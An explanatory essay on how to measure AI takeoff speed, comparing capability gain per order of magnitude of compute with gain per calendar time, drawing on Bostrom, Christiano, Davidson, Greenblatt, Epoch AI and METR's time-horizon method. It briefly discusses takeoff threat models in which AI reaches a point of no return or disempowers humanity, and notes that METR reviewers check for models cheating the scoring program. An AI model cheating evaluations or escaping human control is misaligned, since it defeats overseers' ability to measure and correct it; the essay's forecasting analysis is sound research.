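# Measuring AI takeoff speed: per unit of computation or in calendar time

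## Takeoff speed and the two ways of measuring it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Researchers have disagreed for nearly two decades about how long it would last. Some of the disagreement is about AI itself, and some arises because people use "fast" and "slow" for different quantities. Matthew Barnett compiled *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) because when he asked people who argued for fast or slow takeoff to be specific, they often meant something quite different from what he had assumed.

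Takeoff speed matters because it affects what people can see and do before very powerful AI arrives. According to *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, many of the problems of controlling such AI show up first in weaker systems if takeoff is slow. If it is fast, the danger never looks much more obvious in advance than it does now.

AI takeoff speed is the rate at which AI capability increases. It can be measured per unit of computation used to build the systems or per unit of calendar time. The same course of events can look steady by one measure and explosive by the other.

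### Counting computation

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program over a large body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers along the way. This takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Each operation is a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines "compute" more loosely, as informal shorthand for computing resources in general.) Training compute doesn't measure how long training takes, since a thousand chips running for a month perform the same number of operations as a hundred of the same chips running for ten months.

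Since the numbers are so large, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP is two OOMs larger than a run of 10²⁵.

Training runs grow when chips improve or when developers spend more money on training. Separately, researchers make software progress by finding better algorithms and data, which give the same capability for fewer FLOP. Tom Davidson, who wrote a report on takeoff speeds for the funder Open Philanthropy, collected estimates of these rates in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The number of FLOP a dollar buys was doubling every two and a half years. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, OpenAI put the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at 16 months and the research group Epoch at 10. At OpenAI's rate, a developer could match an existing image model 16 months later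 with half the FLOP.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the improvement in software. A training run with ten times the FLOP and algorithms ten times as efficient has two orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* treat an AI's capability as depending only on effective compute, which is a strong simplification.

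### Clock time

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff in calendar time, from when a machine reaches roughly human level to when it reaches strong superintelligence, "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought that governments could react and developers could test each somewhat stronger system if takeoff lasted decades, but that almost everything would depend on what happened inside one project if it lasted hours.

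The same chapter has a small equation, which the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, eventually including the system's own work, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Both can change during a takeoff, so its length in calendar time reflects their combined effect.

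Cotton-Barratt and Ord draw the boundaries between classes differently from Bostrom. Like him, they measure the time from near-human-level AI to AI far beyond human capacities, but they call a takeoff fast if it takes months and slow if it takes years. They would therefore class a three-year takeoff as slow, whereas Bostrom would class it as moderate.

The endpoints of a takeoff cause more trouble than the boundaries. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, says the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra argues that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do the whole range of human intellectual work) within a year or two tend to have a weaker kind of machine in mind, and so overestimate how long takeoff will last after AGI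 arrives.

Davidson measured takeoff from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by economic value, to AI that could perform all of them. He gave even odds that this would take less than three years, and a 25% chance that it would take less than one. When he used the tasks of AI research and development instead of those of the whole economy, the chance of a takeoff under a year dropped to about 10%, even though his expectations about the world were the same. He calls the numbers "not robust", but the size of that drop is a good reason to check where two people's takeoffs start and stop before comparing their speeds.

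### World output

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 measuring takeoff speed by growth in world output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that is complete before the first one-year doubling begins. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Takeoff is fast if the doublings don't occur in this order. If the four-year interval didn't have to be complete first, every takeoff with a one-year doubling would count as slow, because any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year interval in which it also doubles. Barnett adds a third category, "no takeoff", for the case where output never doubles within a single year.

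An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff describes a world already changing at a rate nobody has lived through. It could also be over in five years, if a one-year doubling immediately followed the four-year one, and Bostrom would class that as moderate.

Whether steady progress in AI would count as slow on this test depends on the specific numbers. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises the worry that AI may have no major effect on the economy until it is almost transformative, so that gradual technical progress would appear as a sudden jump in economic output. A reply works through a simple case. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within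 a year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to the level of human output, which nearly doubles the total. Ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so this case counts as a slow takeoff.

If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. Over the preceding four years, AI has added about 12% to the total. This makes it a fast takeoff, even though AI output grows as smoothly as in the other case.

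Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, makes a more basic objection that output may lag behind the capabilities that matter. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI could cause both that loss and an economic boom, but the two may require different capabilities and take different amounts of time to happen once those capabilities exist. Doubling the world economy probably requires AI cheap enough to do a great many jobs, along with new factories and the displacement of established firms. A single very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run could become the power behind a political faction and barely affect output. Kokotajlo draws a parallel with European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but the growth of world output picked up only around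 1850. He grants that the analogy is imperfect and that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates, but he argues that the two are only loosely connected.

In the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, goes further and expects world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the wait is bureaucracy. Christiano defends his measure by arguing that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first and has almost as large an effect. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees have, by his estimate, at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but nothing like 10% of the human impact on the environment. Christiano had anticipated this example, arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas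 developers will be optimizing their systems for it. We cannot tell from the historical evidence which of them is right about AI.

Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff (how quickly AI improves) from impact takeoff (how quickly its effects on the world grow). He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do 100%. If developers had succeeded in aligning it with human intentions, he guessed it would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of tasks to doing more than 95%. He also gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when systems capable of disempowering humanity arrived, though he warned that this figure was especially shaky. Even so, the chance is too large for anyone overseeing AI research to rely on economic output as an alarm. Output reflects AI systems' abilities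 only after they have been put to work, and overseers need to know what the systems can do before then.

### Past trends

One can also compare AI with its own history. Katja Grace of AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress, and she states its size in years. If scores on a test have risen two points a year and one new system raises them by ten at once, the discontinuity equals five years of progress. Barnett used the opposite idea to define a continuous takeoff, in which powerful AI arrives roughly where an extrapolation of past progress would have put it.

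Choosing which past period to extrapolate from is difficult. Barnett notes that technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800. A careful forecaster working from eighteenth-century trends would therefore have missed the Industrial Revolution.

Cotra measures speed in years of past progress. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last 20 years, would then fit into one calendar year. On the fast view, AI systems first spend months improving AI software while physical technology hardly advances, then produce centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback also needs automated factories and chip production, and the world becomes unrecognizable over a matter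 of years. She suspects that many sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly at most.

### How soon, how long and how smooth

People call a takeoff fast when it starts soon, ends quickly, or comes as a jump. These are separate properties. A takeoff might begin in 2060 and last a week, or begin next year and take a decade. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for reaching AGI soon and having a gradual takeoff. This sounds contradictory if the date of AGI is not separated from what follows it.

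Smoothness and duration are the easiest pair to confuse. In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), Barnett argues that a continuous takeoff does not have to be slow, and gives the example of generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images. In 2014 they made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. Each paper made minor improvements on the last and used more compute, and no single project leapt ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to the points a millimetre away but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. Davidson gave a continuous takeoff about a 15% chance of lasting less than a year.

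Barnett thinks the calendar time from AGI to superintelligence matters less than whether one project suddenly breaks away from the trend. That priority is reasonable for someone who mainly fears a single project outrunning the rest of the world, but less so for someone who has to notice a danger, persuade colleagues and stop a training run, because those steps take weeks or months even if progress is smooth.

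Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024) that a smooth takeoff may even take less calendar time than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, useful AI systems exist early and help develop the next ones, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. Raemon proposes "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements for "slow" and "fast", but holds the view about duration only weakly, as an expectation about the average case. Davidson's simulations lend it some support, since automating research in them cuts the time from 20% to 100% of tasks by a factor of about 2.5.

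Yudkowsky had objected to Christiano's similar claim that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. He replied that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later, so their curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks and reaches the top after it. The two arguments seem to hold different things fixed. For a given difficulty of building superintelligence, early help from AI makes it arrive sooner, but someone who expects gradual progress may well also think superintelligence is harder to build.

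### One path, two descriptions

Suppose a company's models make three equal gains in research ability. Each gain requires ten times the effective compute of the one before, and the three take 12 months, 4 months and 1 month.

| Gain | Effective compute (starting model = 1) | Months taken | Gains per OOM | Gains per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 12 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Second | 100 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
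| Third | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The path is a straight line when plotted against orders of magnitude of effective compute, and an observer who had seen the first two gains could have predicted the size of the third. In calendar time, however, progress became twelve times faster within 17 months. This could happen if AI systems took over the research that produces better chips and algorithms. Sarma and colleagues identify AI's acceleration of AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability.

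The overseers of this research are the people inside and outside AI companies who can slow, change or stop it. Before a dangerous capability arrives, they would have to see it coming, check that the sign is real, decide what to do and do it. Which measure of takeoff speed shows how much warning they have, the one per unit of computation or the one in calendar time?

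## Capability gain per unit of computation

The compute-based measure of takeoff speed is the change in a capability score divided by the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute between the two models:

gain per OOM = (later score − earlier score) / log₁₀(later compute / earlier compute)

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40 on some scale and one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP scores 60, the gain is 10 points per order of magnitude of training compute.

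A single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) is a poor measure of capability gains, because weak models all score close to 0% and strong ones close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by fitting one capability number to each of 179 models, using 1,324 results on 38 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method on a different scale. The paper also estimates the effect of compute within three families of Meta models, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, where it is easier to isolate because models in the same family share their algorithms and data. On average, ten times the training compute added about 0.39 to the capability number. At that rate, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 without better software would take about 500 times the compute, or 2.7 orders of magnitude.

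The scale is logarithmic because it takes equal multiples of compute to bring roughly equal gains. Another 10²⁵ FLOP doubles a run of 10²⁵ FLOP but adds only 1% to a run of 10²⁷. Researchers have found this pattern in scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one that gives a model's error in predicting text:

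error = floor + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), D is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants. Each tenfold increase in N shrinks the middle term by the same fraction, however large the model is. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

Whether the gain per OOM looks constant also depends on which score is used. The capability number in the 2025 paper rises linearly with the logarithm of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. The paper's conversion formula implies that ten times the compute with unchanged software multiplies the time horizon by about four. If compute is plotted in OOMs, the capability number therefore follows a straight line, while the time horizon in hours follows a curve that steepens.

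### What to count as compute

Within a single training run, one can count training steps, the successive adjustments that turn a random network into a finished model. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human at hour 15 of one run to above the best at hour 40, by which point it had used less than three times as much compute as at hour 15. Progress within a run can look misleadingly fast because developers usually make the adjustments smaller towards the end, which improves the late results, and because a model sized for a long run is inefficient early on.

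Comparing finished models avoids this problem. The natural measure is then physical training compute, the FLOP used to train each model. This comparison isolates the effect of compute only if the models share the same software, as those within each Llama family do.

To compare models from different years, researchers use effective compute:

effective compute = A × C

C is training compute in FLOP. A is the software factor, the number of FLOP a developer using a base year's software would need to match one FLOP with today's software. If one FLOP in 2025 achieves as much as ten did in 2020, A is 10 in 2025, with 2020 as the base year.

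Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures the length of takeoff in effective compute. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them, though he found anything from about 1 to 8 plausible. The smaller this gap, the faster the takeoff per unit of compute. The framework assumes that developers reach full capability by improving and scaling up current methods. It doesn't cover a new kind of algorithm that would make capability jump at the same effective compute.

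A company also uses compute for experiments and for running finished models, some of which now help with research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates these uses from training. He defines "effective compute" as the compute for running AI researchers multiplied by their efficiency. Davidson uses the term differently, so their figures can't be compared. Dividing a company's capability gains by all of its research compute would show how much it gets out of its whole stock of chips. But an experiment this year may contribute to a model two years later, so the gains are hard to match to the FLOP that produced them.

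### Estimating the software factor

Researchers estimate the software factor, A, by measuring how much less training compute a later model needs to reach the same score. If one model needed 10²⁵ FLOP and a model trained a year later needs 2 × 10²⁴ to match its score, A has risen fivefold.

Real models rarely match so neatly, so Ho and colleagues in 2024 added time to the scaling law. They assumed that better software multiplies the effective size of a model, and the effective amount of its data, by a constant factor each year. They fitted about 90 versions of this formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and chose one that predicted held-out results well. Since compute is proportional to size times data, the two growth rates add up:

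1/T(compute) = 1/T(size) + 1/T(data)

where T is a doubling time. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. That is about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3.

This estimate covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, in which developers tune the model to follow instructions or reward it for solving problems. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a much wider definition of software, which includes data, fine-tuning and techniques applied when the model runs. The formula also treats every company's software as equally good at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

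In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues used capability numbers instead of prediction error. Their formula is

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where ln is the natural logarithm. They measured the slope k within each Llama family and averaged the results to get 0.168 (this is the 0.39 per OOM above, stated per factor of e). Then they worked out b, which stands for software quality, for models at the frontier. It rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e to the power 1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

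The slope k is the weak point because each family contains only four models. The Llama 2 slope alone gives a fourfold yearly fall, and the Llama 3.1 slope gives a twentyfold one. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50 times. A low k makes software progress look fast, because if extra compute adds little capability, software must account for more of the observed gains.

If one uses this formula to convert every rise in b into extra effective compute at the rate k, capability at every date equals k times the logarithm of effective compute, plus a constant. The gain per OOM of effective compute can then never change. If AI systems took over research and made ten years' worth of discoveries in one year, the formula would show a huge rise in effective compute but the same gain per OOM as before. Testing whether the gain per OOM has really changed requires an estimate of A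 that doesn't come from this formula.

### The highest estimates

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a simpler method. Scher chose about a dozen score levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to see how fast the compute needed was falling. The median rate was 16-fold a year. A mean weighted by how much he trusted each line gave 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. His overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

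Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show why he takes such numbers seriously. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks.

The method is sensitive to individual models. At one score level the required compute fell about twofold a year, and at another about 30,000-fold. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the score levels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, but AI software had not improved that much in a week. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 benchmark paper, objected that inefficient models such as Grok 3 drove the whole result. Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B and got estimates of 44-fold and 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the objection. Shah still thought the estimates were too high, partly because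 developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, but he agreed that threefold was too low. When both forecast how far the compute needed for one high score would fall over the following year, Scher's central guess was 20-fold and Shah's about 13-fold.

Both were forecasting catch-up, which is how quickly others can match an existing capability using little compute. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because it depends on what a developer could have achieved with older software and far more compute, which usually nobody tried. Catch-up can be faster because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to match an existing capability, but that doesn't show that the same reduction would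 apply to advancing the frontier. Takeoff depends mainly on frontier progress, so Scher's figures probably overstate the software factor relevant to takeoff.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects these and other estimates and gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. It calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess might change from day to day.

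| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Yearly fall in training compute for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with a yearly software gain | About 3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training, frontier models | Slope within model families, then software quality over time | About 6× (range 1–50×) |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | Line through the cheapest models at each score | 16× (median) to 57× (weighted mean) |
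| Epoch AI | All training | Judgement based on several studies | About 10× (80% interval 2–50×) |

Three of the lower estimates listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* put the halving time between 6 and 8 months. One is the pre-training estimate, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from the price of running open models. There is no strong reason to expect them to be equal.

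Disagreement about how fast software improves changes the estimated capability gain per order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute. According to the 2025 paper, the capability of frontier models was rising by 0.55 a year, and Tadepalli puts the growth of frontier training compute at 4.5 times a year. If software improves threefold a year, these figures give a gain of 0.49 per OOM. If it improves 60-fold, the highest estimate, the gain is 0.23, about half as much. The disagreement also affects any conversion into months.

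### Gains that depend on scale

The estimates so far treat A as a single number at any given date. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training two kinds of language model at several sizes. They compared the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with the modern Transformer, the design on which today's language models build. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

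The researchers extrapolated this widening gap to the largest training runs. Tadepalli reports a total gain of 6,930-fold from 2012 to 2023, of which 2,700-fold comes from changes that help more at larger scale. Everything else the researchers tested accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.6. Most of the 2,700-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, and most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and training data.

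If existing algorithms become more valuable at larger scales, a company that buys ten times as many chips gets more than one order of magnitude of effective compute. A company with a fixed stock of chips would see slower software progress than the historical trend suggests, because some gains credited to research may have come partly from spending on chips.

The conclusions concern runs of about 10²³ FLOP, but they are extrapolated from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs. The results imply that the Transformer alone brought a nearly 600-fold gain at that larger scale, whereas Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* puts the gain at 10- to 50-fold. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data, which may account for much of recent progress. Epoch AI points out that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute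 grew little, which is hard to explain by scale. The finding that some algorithms gain more from scale than others seems solid, but the size of the effect at the frontier is much less certain.

### What ten times the effective compute buys

Capability numbers such as 0.39 mean little to most people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, has tried to express the gain in terms of human ability. He guesses that once AI systems have fully automated AI research, each tenfold increase in effective compute from better algorithms could let developers run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more skilled.

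A standard deviation measures the spread of ability among people in a profession. In a profession of two million, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone two above ranks about 50,000th, three above 2,700th, and four above 63rd. Greenblatt also offers a simpler version, in which each OOM improves an AI's rank among professionals 20-fold. The two versions roughly agree for very good humans but diverge above the human range, where each further standard deviation improves rank by a larger factor than the last. He prefers standard deviations there because the best Go programs seem to be further beyond human players than the simpler version would predict.

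His main evidence is a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a US college admission test, by 1.2 on the law school admission test and by 1.9 on a calculus exam. He estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute, so the gain was about one standard deviation per OOM. Two other comparisons raise his estimate. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per OOM, and AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4, though applying either to language models takes a lot of guesswork.

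He also looked at OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. From o1-preview to o1 to o3, each model did about one standard deviation better than the last in programming contests. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was similar. This again gives about one standard deviation per order of magnitude of compute.

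A commenter objected that the tenfold steps apply only to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries problems and training rewards its successes. If all three models had the same pre-training, and o3 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, then o1 used a tenth as much for reinforcement learning, and o3's total compute was less than twice o1's. Measured against total compute, one standard deviation would have taken only about a quarter of an OOM, so the estimate would be far too low.

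Greenblatt replied that it was probably only a little too low. Developers had used much less reinforcement learning on these tasks than was optimal, so scaling it up brought most of the benefit. He expects that scaling both stages of training in the best proportion would have produced about the same gain per OOM. That is plausible, but it means the figure describes a hypothetical balanced expansion rather than the one OpenAI carried out. Any model series in which one stage of training grew much faster than the others could likewise give a misleading estimate of the gain per OOM.

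Greenblatt describes the error bars on his estimate as huge and expects the gain at today's level of capability to be lower, so the figure is most useful as a rough guide to scale. By his estimate, two OOMs would move a system from 50,000th place in a profession of two million to the top few dozen.

### Sudden jumps in test scores

A smooth rise in compute can produce a sudden jump in a test score. Researchers call these jumps emergent abilities and have argued about whether they reflect sudden changes in the models or only how the tests measure performance.

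The formula behind the capability numbers in the 2025 paper shows how a test can create a jump:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Here s is the steepness of the benchmark, which is high when its questions are all about equally hard. On a steep benchmark, equal gains in capability can raise the score by very different amounts. If s is 10 and each OOM of compute adds 0.39 to capability, a model two OOMs short of the benchmark's difficulty scores about 0.04%, and a model one OOM short scores 2%. The next OOM raises the score to 50%, and one more raises it to 98%.

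All-or-nothing scoring has a similar effect. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. Scoring each step separately would show steady improvement.

Such explanations seem to account for much of the pattern on broad benchmarks. A single smoothly rising capability number predicts scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks that have more than 40 results (1 would be a perfect fit). An average over hundreds of questions could still hide an abrupt change in one skill, so whether particular abilities jump remains unsettled. Some training methods also seem to need a minimum scale. Epoch AI suggests that rewarding a model for good reasoning would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became very valuable with models the size of GPT-4. A developer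 who first applied the method to a large model could see a real jump.

For overseers, a jump can matter even if the underlying ability grew smoothly. A cyberattack works only if every step does, so the success rate for the whole task is what counts. It is also hard to tell from a score near zero how far a model is from succeeding. In the example above, 0.04% and 2% could both pass for failure, although the second model is only one OOM from succeeding half the time. Overseers would get earlier warning from scoring each step separately or testing models on easier versions of the task.

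### Compute spent at run time

A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it runs. On the index that Scher used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 when it reasoned at length and 41 when it didn't. This gain of about nine points required no additional training compute, so it appears as a vertical jump on a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

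If researchers ignore the compute used to run a model, they credit the gain it produces to better training. Scher's estimate partly does this, because it uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort but counts only pre-training compute. Scher thinks the problem is small because running a model usually costs little compared with what many attackers could afford. He cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replies that models are still far from the point where run-time cost stops mattering, and that this cost is significant for the hardest tasks they can usefully do today.

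Both approaches can be right, because they suit different uses. An assessment of whether an attacker could misuse a model should measure what the model can do with as much compute as the attacker can afford. A forecast of how fast AI research will speed up depends on how many automated researchers a company can run at once. With a fixed amount of compute, the company can run only a hundredth as many if each answer takes a hundred times the compute.

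Developers can trade training compute against run-time compute. Tadepalli cites an estimate that one to two extra orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute can save about one OOM at run time. The cleanest approach is therefore to report a score together with both amounts, or to fix a run-time budget and compare models within it. Otherwise, the gain per OOM of training compute mixes the effects of better models and longer thinking. Tadepalli's main evidence on software progress is that, for open models, the run-time cost of reaching a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell about threefold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

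### Counting the FLOP

Even the number of FLOP is uncertain. Well-tuned training runs reach about 35–50% of a chip's advertised maximum speed, and poorly tuned ones can fall to 10–20%. An outsider who knows only the number of chips and the length of a run could therefore be wrong by up to a factor of five, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. The 6 × N × D rule, which estimates FLOP from model size (N) and the amount of training data (D), avoids this problem if the developer publishes both.

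Chips also differ in what one operation accomplishes. Some use less precise numbers, which lets them do more operations per second. The RNGD chip from the South Korean company FuriosaAI replaces the usual matrix multiplications with larger operations called tensor contractions, and does more computation per piece of data. As chip designs diverge, FLOP counts will become a less reliable measure of useful work. So far this error is probably small compared with the disagreement over software progress, which could be anywhere from half an order of magnitude to nearly two per year.

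The largest gap in the evidence is for the most capable models. There are no good public estimates of training compute for the closed models of 2026, and very little public data on how much compute any developer spends on post-training. Scher had to leave out OpenAI's o1 for this reason, though o1 would have reached Grok 3's score level first and may have used less compute. Outsiders can measure the gain per OOM for open models and some older closed ones, but only the developers have the data to measure it for the systems most likely to begin a takeoff.

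## Capability gain per unit of calendar time

Outsiders seldom know how much compute a developer spent on a closed model, but they know when it came out and can usually test it. That is enough to measure progress in calendar time. One can choose two milestones and count the months between them, as Bostrom and Davidson did for takeoff, or compute a rate:

gain per year = (later score − earlier score) / years between the two models

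For a quantity that grows by repeated multiplication, researchers usually give the doubling time instead:

doubling time = time elapsed / log₂(later value / earlier value)

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The time horizon therefore grew from one hour to about five in nine months. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days on average.

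### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Since January 2026 the test has had 228 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To find out how long a task takes a person, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) They start each task without background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours and someone who already knew the code less time.

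A model then tries each task six times, with software around it that lets it use tools. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

where t is the human time for a task, s is the steepness of the curve and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. On such a curve, a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 25-hour tasks.

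The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often read it as the length of time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. A model's success rate also varies between tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the original set of tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

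METR plots the horizons of the best models of their time against their release dates, with the horizons on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. For models up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than either linear growth or a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and reaches infinity at a finite date. Horizons up to then therefore grew very fast but at a roughly constant percentage rate, without the hyperbolic growth that some theories of takeoff predict.

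### How the doubling time depends on the window

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 table lists three doubling times, depending on where the trend line starts. The last two columns are calculated from the doubling times.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time for a 5-hour horizon to reach 167 hours (a working month) |
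|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 1.2 years |

The later the line starts, the steeper it is, which suggests that growth sped up. It is hard to say by how much. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the window since 2023 and none for the window since 2024, which contains few models.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time of the time horizon since 2024 was 109 days on the older set of 170 tasks and 89 days on the new set. Progress appeared about a fifth faster mainly because the tasks had changed. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

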